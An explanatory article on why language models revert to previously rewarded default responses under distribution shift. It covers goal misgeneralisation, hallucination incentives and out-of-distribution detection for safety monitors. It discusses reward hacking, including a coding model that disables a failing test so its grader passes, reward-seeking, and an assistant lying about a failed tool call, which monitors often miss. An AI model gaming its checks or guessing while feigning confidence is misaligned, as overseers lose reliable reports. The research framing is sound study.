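# How distribution shift leads language models to exploit familiar high-reward patterns

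## What distribution shift, reward and shortcuts mean for a language model

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text, its training data, and uses them to produce new text. The inputs it receives in use never match the training data exactly, and machine-learning researchers call this difference distribution shift. Much of this shift is harmless, and a model trained on thousands of cover letters can write one to a company founded last week. Problems are more likely with unfamiliar inputs, which call for knowledge or patterns that the training data represent poorly. The model still produces an answer to these inputs. One hypothesis is that this answer tends to follow a pattern that earned high reward in training, and that a good test score can hide how little reasoning went into it.

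In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each time, the model gave a date in the requested format instead of saying it didn't know. This may be partly due to what each stage of training favours.

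### What each stage of training rewards

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text taken largely from the web. Training lowers the loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody grades the model's answers at this stage, so the nearest thing to high reward is a close fit to the text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no later training, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued as if the text were a web page, moving on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

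Pretraining alone yields confident mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to text leads to some plausible falsehoods even if every sentence in the training data is true. The effect is clearest for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

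Supervised finetuning comes next. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists only of requests paired with good responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, an open model the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million. High reward at this stage, if the phrase applies at all, means matching the example token by token. Tülu 3 405B, after this stage and later ones, completed the sentence about the president with his name and dates of office and then stopped.

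Reinforcement learning changes what the training signal measures. The model writes a whole answer, a separate process scores it, and training makes the choices that led to high-scoring answers more likely. No one has to supply an ideal answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model. It learns from human comparisons between answers to predict how good an answer is. A high reward in RLHF means the reward model predicts that people would approve of the answer, which is slightly different from people actually approving of it and very different from the answer being true.

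The other common source of reward is a verifier, a program that checks an answer and grants or withholds reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and described it as RLHF with a verification function in place of the reward model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which the function returns 1 if the answer equals a stored correct answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check may be a set of unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. The model receives a high reward whenever its answer passes the check, regardless of how it produced that answer.

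Developers commonly use the same objective in both cases:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and r the score. E denotes the average over prompts and over answers that the model generates. KL measures how far the current model π has moved from π₀, the model with which reinforcement learning began. β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement, so a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting behaviour to raise its score. Reward therefore acts on a model that already has tendencies from pretraining and finetuning, which makes it hard to say afterwards which stage a given habit came from. Lambert puts the reinforcement-learning stage at about 5 per cent of the computing for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, and reports a dramatic rise in computing for this stage since then.

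Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, also reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that reports its uncertainty correctly and a Model B that is otherwise similar but always guesses. Model B scores higher. If the question asks for someone's birthday, a random date is right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know", which always gets zero. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to guess.

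### Where the shift can occur

For a language model, distribution shift occurs most obviously in the prompt. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to push GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, outside its training distribution with the question "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?" GPT-3 treated it as an ordinary question and answered "the ideas of a sleep furiously". Many different models can perform equally well on the same training data and on held-out data of the same kind, yet behave quite differently on inputs like this one.

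Shift can also occur in the model's own answers, even when the prompts stay ordinary. As reinforcement learning changes the model, its answers drift away from the ones the reward model learned to judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) considers this more serious than a shift that affects only the model being trained, because further training can sometimes repair that model as long as the reward model still works. Strong optimisation makes the problem worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), it pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where surface signs of quality come to dominate the score.

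A model's own behaviour can lead it into situations unlike those in training, even without a reward model. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a small grid game to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields gave no reward, but they protected the agent and destroyed monsters on contact. In the 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. When run for 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept picking up shields instead of focusing on apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

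Finally, the task or its scoring can change while everything else looks familiar. Suppose a wrong answer now loses as many points as a right one earns. A guess is then worth making only if it has a better than even chance of being right, and the birthday guesses that helped Model B now lower its expected score. Shah and colleagues tested a changed task on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions. Each expression had two unknown values, which the model was supposed to ask for before calculating. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and produced the right answer only after the user had told it.

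### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of a learned pattern that persists after it stops being useful comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other rewards. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

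The reward was correct, since only the coin triggered it. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical reward on every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, after training in which the right and wrong goals earned the same reward. "Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

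In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small gap could plausibly come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. When the standard agent got the coin, it may usually have been because the coin happened to be on its route, not because the agent was seeking it.

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which an agent earns high reward or a high score without doing the intended task. Leike and colleagues divide it into reward gaming, where the reward function rewards behaviour that it should not, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The coin agent does neither, and its reward is low once the coin moves. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking,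 but the two are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. The coin agent's reward function was already accurate, so the agent needed more varied training levels rather than a better reward function.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur together. In a real language model, it can be hard to tell which one is present. InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although OpenAI had finetuned it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suggest that training contained few harmful requests, so being informative always earned the same reward as being informative only when it was safe. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. If they preferred answers like this one, the reward itself was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation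 is correct.

A shortcut is an easier procedure that replaces the reasoning a task was meant to require. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. Testing it on more scans from the original hospitals could not have exposed the shortcut, because the shortcut worked on those scans too. A language model might similarly guess an answer and then invent a derivation for it. If a verifier checks only the final answer, a correct guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, so the shortcut is also a reward hack.

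A model's reasoning is brittle when the model answers familiar inputs correctly but fails after changes that should not matter, such as a new name in a word problem, or that call for a simple adjustment, such as a new number. A perturbation test checks for brittleness by changing a known problem in a controlled way and comparing the results. Brittleness is a reason to suspect a shortcut, though the model might instead have learned the proper method and be applying it unreliably.

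### Three explanations for one output

Suppose a coding model receives a program with a failing test and, instead of repairing the program, marks the test so that it will not run. Any of three causes could produce this same edit. The model may be unable to find the bug. Skipping difficult tests may have been rewarded often enough in training to become its default response, which is the kind of answer a model gives when the input does little to guide it. Or the model may have worked out that the grader counts only failing tests, and skipped the test for that reason. This last case is reward-seeking, which means changing behaviour according to what the model believes its grader will reward.

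In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use test-skipping to illustrate how a model can hack its reward through a narrow habit, without ever reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model, meanwhile, can behave perfectly well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. Distinguishing such a habit from reward-seeking therefore requires changing the model's beliefs about the grader, which they attempt in their experiments.

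Inability is somewhat easier to check. Shah and colleagues provisionally propose counting a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, through a better prompt or a few training examples, quickly makes it perform well. GPT-3 passes this test for the question about green ideas, since Kenton and colleagues report that it responded suitably once the prompt included sample replies to nonsense. It still gave nonsense answers to many other nonsense questions, so the ability was patchy at best.

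The right response to a failure depends on whether it comes from incompetence or from pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its environment and a learned reward model. Improving the environment model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the reward model is biased, it could also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

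### Three claims that need separate evidence

The hypothesis that distribution shift leads language models back to familiar high-reward patterns combines three claims. The reversion claim is that a model's answers move towards a default response as inputs become less familiar. The reward claim is that past reward shapes this default, so a model trained under a different reward would have a different default. The concealment claim is that ordinary scoring does not reveal any of this, because an answer produced by default or by a shortcut can get the same mark as one produced by sound reasoning.

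Distribution shift, reward and shortcuts each need their own evidence. Gopher's "What's 6?" looks like reversion, but the pattern came from ten examples in a prompt, and no reward was involved. The coin agent learned its habit from reward, but it played a game and produced no language, and its failure showed in the score as soon as the coin moved. The pneumonia program's good results on familiar scans concealed a shortcut, but the program was not trained by reinforcement learning. To support the whole hypothesis, a study would have to vary both how familiar the input is and what training rewarded, then examine how the model reached its answers as well as how many were right.

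## Why a model may revert to whatever paid best in training

Suppose a neural network had to give one fixed output for every input. Its best choice would be the output with the lowest average loss on the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the optimal constant solution and write it as

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

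Here yᵢ is the correct output for training example i, N is the number of examples and L is the loss. argmin_f means the value of f that makes the expression smallest. For a network that sorts photographs into classes, f* is normally the share of each class in the training set. If 70 per cent of the training photographs showed cats, f* would give every new photograph a 70 per cent chance of showing a cat. For a network trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, f* is the average of the correct values in the training set.

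Kang and colleagues hypothesize that real networks, although they see their inputs, behave more like the blind network as those inputs become less like the training data. They found this pattern on eight datasets, with several network designs and three loss functions. Seven of the datasets contained images and one contained Amazon reviews. The networks produced labels and numbers, so these results don't directly show what happens when a model writes text.

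### How the input drops out

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers called bias terms, and passes the result on. In a trained network, the weights respond mainly to a small set of directions, largely those that training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so the multiplication removes much of its signal, and the signal shrinks further at each layer. The final output therefore depends mostly on the bias terms, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored.

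Kang and colleagues also prove part of this for a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes. If the network is deep and wide enough, training by very small steps leaves each layer sensitive to little more than a single direction. The network produces a small output when an input's representation at any layer has only a small component along that direction. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that this happens with unfamiliar inputs. Their result that the bias term approximates the optimal constant solution assumes that the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

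Networks do not always revert in this way. When researchers altered images of handwritten digits specifically to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the optimal constant solution, and the signal inside the network grew instead of shrinking. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted when the photographs were blurry but not when they were speckled with noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore strongly trigger a familiar cue and push the network's output further toward a wrong answer.

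Older results seem to contradict reversion. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on networks built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Hein and colleagues showed that such networks can make arbitrarily confident predictions far from the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that the output of a basic ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. Unless that line has zero slope, the output keeps rising or falling instead of settling at a constant.

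These results concern inputs whose values grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues' theorem covers inputs of bounded size. A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed list, so a question is unfamiliar because of its content, not because its input values are large. The bounded setting is therefore closer to that of language models, although neither theorem covers them.

### The default after finetuning

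A language model already has knowledge from pretraining when finetuning begins, so its default response should depend on more than the average of its finetuning data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a small part of the finetuning data determines this response. When a finetuning example asks about something the model learned in pretraining, the model can use that knowledge to connect the question to the right answer. Other examples require knowledge the model never acquired. It can't easily learn the right answer to each of these, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer tends to go with such questions.

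The best it can do in this way is a blind guess:

P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ_{i ∈ D_unf} L(P(y), sᵢ)

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar finetuning examples, and sᵢ is the training signal for example i, either a target answer or a reward function. P(y) assigns a probability to each possible answer y, regardless of the question. The hypothesis is that the model learns this distribution for the unfamiliar examples and falls back on it when later given unfamiliar questions. The formula resembles the one for the optimal constant solution, but sums only over unfamiliar examples.

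In supervised finetuning, P_unf is the distribution of target answers among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose the correct answers in a multiple-choice dataset are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to the unfamiliar questions are split evenly between B and C. The model's answers to new unfamiliar questions should then drift towards that same split.

Under reinforcement learning, P_unf is the distribution of answers with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. If B is correct for 30 per cent of the unfamiliar questions and every other option is correct less often, reinforcement learning favours answering B every time, while supervised finetuning on the same questions favours answering B 30 per cent of the time. The formula leaves out the KL penalty. If that penalty is strong, the default would come partly from earlier stages of training.

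"Whatever paid best" therefore refers to the model's default, the response with the best average reward on questions it could not answer. This may be quite different from the response that earned the most reward overall. A model might earn its highest rewards from confident, correct answers to familiar questions and still learn to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones.

### When a guess is worth making

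Kang and colleagues illustrate this with two reward schemes for questions with four options, A to D, and a fifth response that means abstaining. In both schemes a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one costs 3. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

When a model doesn't know the answer, guessing is better if abstaining loses 3 points, as a wrong answer does, but abstaining is better if it scores 0. Both schemes give the same score for a right answer and the same penalty for a wrong one, so a model that knew every answer would earn the same reward under either. They differ only in what the model learns to do when it doesn't know. In experiments with a small Llama model, its default behavior shifted in the predicted directions.

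The same calculation works for a model that has some idea of the answer. If it is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average. This is above 0 only when p is more than 0.6, so a model that can abstain for 0 points should answer only if it is more than 60 per cent confident. When abstaining costs 3 points, any chance of being right makes an answer worthwhile. In general, if a right answer scores c, a wrong one w and abstaining a, answering pays when

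p > (a − w) / (c − w)

| Right / wrong / abstain | Random guess among four | Abstaining | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 / −3 / −3 | −1.75 | −3 | above 0% |
| +2 / −3 / 0 | −1.75 | 0 | above 60% |
| +1 / 0 / 0 | 0.25 | 0 | above 0% |
| +1 / −1 / 0 | −0.5 | 0 | above 50% |
| +1 / −4 / 0 | −2.75 | 0 | above 80% |

The 2023 study used the scheme in the last row for an image task with ten classes, where a random guess is worth −3.5. One network learned to predict the reward for each choice, including abstaining, and the system picked the choice with the highest prediction. As the images became less like those in training, the predictions approached the average rewards of −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its training always treated the true class as the right choice. The two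 systems did about equally well on images like those in training, so testing only on such images would have revealed little of this difference.

### Grading that rewards guesses

The third row of the table is the right-or-wrong grading that most benchmarks use. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. At least one answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. This also holds for a model that can search the web, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing conclusive. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

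Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would score 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. The 60 per cent threshold in Kang and colleagues' example follows the same rule on a different scale, since the ratio of its penalty to its reward is 3/2, which equals 0.6/0.4.

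Their argument concerns test scores, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends it to the reward itself. In the kind of reinforcement learning it discusses, the model writes several answers to a maths problem and learns from how their rewards compare. Only an answer that matches the stored number gets any reward, so declining never does. The incentive to guess is weaker on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, because a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a random number is almost never right. If every answer in the group scores zero, the comparison favours none of them, so training gives the model no reason to prefer guessing to declining. A habit of guessing would have to come from questions the model sometimes gets right, then carry over to questions it can't answer at all. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* assumes that this happens, but the scoring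 rule alone can't establish it.

Changing the reward does change behaviour, though not always toward what would score highest. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), one of several attempts to reward models for abstaining, found that adjusting this reward directly traded accuracy against wrong answers. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards eliminated abstention entirely on factual questions, while the +1/−1/0 scheme often led models to abstain on every question. A model that could tell which answers it knew would score higher by answering only those questions. But if it is right less than half the time overall, abstaining on everything still scores better than answering everything, and always abstaining may be easier to learn than abstaining selectively.

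None of this shows whether a particular wrong answer comes from ignorance or from an incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. The incentive arises only when the model lacks the fact, so the two causes usually occur together.

### A wrong goal that costs almost nothing in training

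A bad default can come from a reward that favours it, but as the coin agent showed, it can also survive training with a correct reward if the situations that would expose it are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse this with the example of a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is during training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the cheese is somewhere else.

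Let α be the proportion of these revealing mazes in training and β their proportion once the agent is in use. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and V(π; Λ) is its average score on the true goal over a set of mazes Λ, with scores between 0 and 1. In each revealing maze, at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly scores more than C below the best possible on the true goal. In every other maze, pursuing the proxy perfectly also achieves the true goal perfectly. Ordinary training maximises the average score only approximately, so suppose it accepts any policy within ε of the best.

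The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, some policy satisfies both

V(π; train) ≥ max V(train) − ε

V(π; use) < max V(use) − βC

and is also perfect at pursuing the proxy in use. To see why, take a policy that always pursues the proxy. It loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 point in each revealing maze, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than C in a proportion β of the mazes. If 1 per cent of training mazes are revealing, compared with all of those in use, and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 afterwards.

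The second theorem concerns a different training objective. Regret, G(π; Λ), is the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score on the same mazes. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the mazes to make it as large as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε

then

V(π; use) ≥ max V(use) − ε

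The adversary could have chosen the mazes the agent meets in use, so the agent's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because the agent can see which maze it is in and a single policy can be optimal in every maze. The agent's regret in use is therefore at most ε.

The first theorem proves that a policy with the wrong goal can pass training, but not that training tends to produce one. Whether it does depends on which policies are easier to learn, which the theorem does not model. The second theorem assumes that the revealing situations are available for training and that the reward is reliable in them.

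In three small maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until levels that exposed the wrong goal made up about 10 per cent of training in two games and 1 per cent in the third. Regret-based methods generally needed fewer of these levels, but still failed when the levels were so rare that the adversary seldom found one. In one game, a regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it used the best score it had seen so far as its estimate of the best possible score, and this estimate was often too low.

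For a language model, the proxy could be "always give an answer" and the true goal "answer only when likely to be right". Suppose abstaining correctly scores 0, as in Kang and colleagues' better scheme, but only 1 per cent of the training questions are unfamiliar. Guessing at random loses 1.75 points per unfamiliar question, but only 0.0175 points averaged over all questions. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum could therefore leave the habit of guessing in place. The default-response formula assumes that training has found the best blind guess for unfamiliar examples, which may not be true if there are too few of them to affect the total score much.

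### Where the arguments stop

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account explains how models answer entirely unfamiliar questions, but that many real questions are partly familiar. A model may know that someone was a nineteenth-century chemist without knowing where she was born. A sensible guess at her birthplace would use her century and profession, but P_unf doesn't depend on the question at all. The formula doesn't specify how much the answer would rely on partial knowledge rather than the default.

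For long answers, the default would have to be a style, such as a certain level of detail, because no single biography could be a default for every person. The behaviour that the reward favours also depends on whether it scores each fact or the whole answer. Kang and colleagues score long answers fact by fact, with +2 for each true statement and −3 for each false one, so omitting a doubtful fact is a way of abstaining on it. If the whole answer instead earned +2 when every fact was right and −3 when any was wrong, an answer with ten independent facts, each 95 per cent likely to be true, would be entirely correct just under 60 per cent of the time. Abstaining would then be slightly better than giving the answer, although every fact in it would be worth including on its own. In practice, a reward model often supplies the score, and it may also score unfamiliar facts incorrectly.

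The arguments also rest on different assumptions about how well a model can recognise its own uncertainty. Kang and colleagues' default does not depend on the content of an unfamiliar question, but the model must still detect that the question is unfamiliar, or it would give the default to familiar questions too. A model with finer awareness could do better than any fixed default by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. Some evidence for such awareness comes from OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse afterwards.

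A model that knew how uncertain it was would still have an incentive to guess under right-or-wrong grading. Even with a 5 per cent chance of being right, it would score more on average by answering than by abstaining. Its answer would then be a deliberate guess on that particular question, even if it looked exactly like a default response.

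## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

To test whether a model's answers move towards a default as inputs become less familiar, researchers need a measure of familiarity. If they have the training data, they can compare new inputs with it directly. For most released models they don't have it, so they have to infer what the model has seen from how it behaves.

The formal definition is simple. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, count an input x as out of distribution when

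p(x) < ε

Here p is the probability distribution the training inputs came from, and ε is a small threshold. Nobody knows p for human language, so detectors replace it with a score that should rank inputs in roughly the same order. Researchers pick a cut-off for this score, often one that accepts 95 per cent of held-out inputs of the same kind as the training data.

### Perplexity

The most direct score uses a language model's own next-token probabilities. For a text of L tokens, the log-perplexity is

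−(1/L) Σₗ log p(yₗ | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural log of the probability the model gives each token. If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 1/100, the perplexity is 100. A text that resembles the training data should be easy to predict and so have low perplexity.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, finetuned a model to predict safe conversations and treated high perplexity on a new conversation as a warning sign. This worked well for extremely flattering replies, which contained many surprising tokens, but poorly when an assistant lied about a failed call to another program. In that case only a few tokens were surprising, and perplexity averages over all of them.

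Perplexity also rises when a text could reasonably have continued in many ways. Hofmann and colleagues use this to explain why perplexity did badly with a summarising model but was competitive with other scores in translation, where the source sentence leaves less choice of wording.

### Distance between embeddings

Inside a network, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new text's embedding lies from those of the training texts, allowing for how much the training texts vary in each direction. Researchers first average the token embeddings in each training text to get one vector per text. They then compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary separately and together. For a new text with average vector z, the squared distance is

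d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squared distances from the training mean, each measured in standard deviations. A feature 3 units from its mean adds 9 to the total if its standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if its standard deviation is 3. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance from the input to the closest training texts.

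Averaging can hide a shift here too. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has tokens near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to give more weight.

Distance can even rank inputs backwards. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) measured how far toxic and non-toxic texts lay from a non-toxic reference set. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a random toxic text scores as less familiar than a random non-toxic one, where 0.5 is chance. On one hate-speech dataset, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, while a classifier trained with labels on the same features had an AUROC of 0.644.

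The toxic texts' centre was further from the reference, but the texts clustered more tightly around their centre. A group's average squared distance from a reference point is the squared distance of its centre from that point plus the average squared distance of its members from the centre. For example, if familiar points lie at −3 and 3, their average squared distance from 0 is 9, while unfamiliar points clustered at 2 have an average of only 4, even though their centre is further from 0.

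Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. When Saghir compared spam and ordinary messages of similar length, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530. The size of the drop suggests that the detector had mostly been responding to length, although matching by length also changes which messages are compared.

### Confidence and energy

Classifiers produce a raw number, or logit, for each class and convert these numbers into probabilities. The simplest confidence score is the largest of the probabilities. The energy score, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defines it, uses the logits f_c directly:

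E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T)

T is a constant, usually set to 1. Familiar inputs tend to have strongly negative energies, and unfamiliar ones less negative energies. Logits of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and −9, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. With T = 1, the two pairs have energies of about −10 and −1, so the energy score keeps information that the confidence score discards.

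Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that such scores measure uncertainty about which known class to choose, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. It may also be unsure about a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog. Distances have a related problem, because training doesn't push a network to learn features its task doesn't need. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

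Confidence is harder still to define for a model that writes text. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space* that the probability of a written answer depends on its length and exact wording. A model could be sure that the capital of France is Paris and still give any one sentence saying so a low probability, because it splits the total among many possible wordings. Asking the model how confident it is avoids this problem, but the stated confidence is often too high.

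### Error rates when the training data are available

Hofmann and colleagues tested several scores on two models whose training sets they had, one that summarises BBC articles and one that translates English into French. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that passed as familiar when the cut-off accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones. All the scores in the table use the model's output. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

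| Score | Summarising | Translating |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63% | 77% |
| Entropy | 56% | 78% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42% | 84% |
| Nearest neighbour | 39% | 81% |
| AP-OOD | 16% | 70% |

These averages hide large differences between kinds of text. When computed from the input instead, the Mahalanobis distance missed 0.2 per cent of casual dialogues but 92 per cent of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. These news articles resemble the BBC articles used in training, but Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summarising model trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A shift too small for the detector to flag can therefore still trigger what looks very much like a default response.

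Feng and colleagues trained a safety monitor on a restricted set of conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from that set, including jailbreaks and extreme flattery. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations, the monitor caught 38.8 per cent of the misbehaviour on average. Adding a detector based on perplexity raised this to 43.1 per cent, adding one based on Mahalanobis distance raised it to 44.8 per cent, and adding both raised it to 45.7 per cent. Even with both, the monitor caught under 1 per cent of the conversations containing insecure code.

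The 1 per cent false-alarm rate also held only for familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the monitor alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9 per cent with perplexity added and 98.4 per cent with Mahalanobis distance added. The distance score correctly marked the Swahili conversations as unfamiliar, but that did not make them unsafe. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data cut its false-alarm rate to 7.6 per cent.

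### The unfamiliarity score

Scores based on a model's output can make the reversion claim circular. Under this claim, a model's answers change as inputs become less familiar. If researchers judge familiarity from those same answers, they may find this pattern simply because of how they measured familiarity.

In their finetuning study, Kang and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring familiarity on the model before finetuning it. They show the pretrained model a few solved examples from the same task (few-shot prompting) and then ask it the question. The worse it does, the higher the question's unfamiliarity score. For TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they sample 12 answers and count how many are wrong. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the score is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option. This is about 0.11 when p is 0.9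 and about 1.39 when p is 0.25, the equivalent of an even guess among four options.

The test questions come from the same datasets as the finetuning questions, so they have the same style and format. They differ in whether pretraining supplied the necessary knowledge. This matters because Kang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift by their effects. Models tend to give plausible but false answers to questions that go beyond what they learned in pretraining, and nonsense in response to prompts unlike anything in the finetuning data.

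The score takes little compute to calculate and doesn't require access to the pretraining data, but it requires the pretrained model and a correct answer for every question. It also treats all errors alike, whether the model lacked a fact or made a mistake in a long calculation.

### How far training has moved the model

The KL divergence that penalises movement away from the starting model in reinforcement learning compares two models on the same input. It doesn't measure how far that input lies from the training data. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token, it is

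KL(P, Q) = Σ P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)]

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and after training these become 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the trained model from the starting model is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.989 − 0.195 ≈ 0.79

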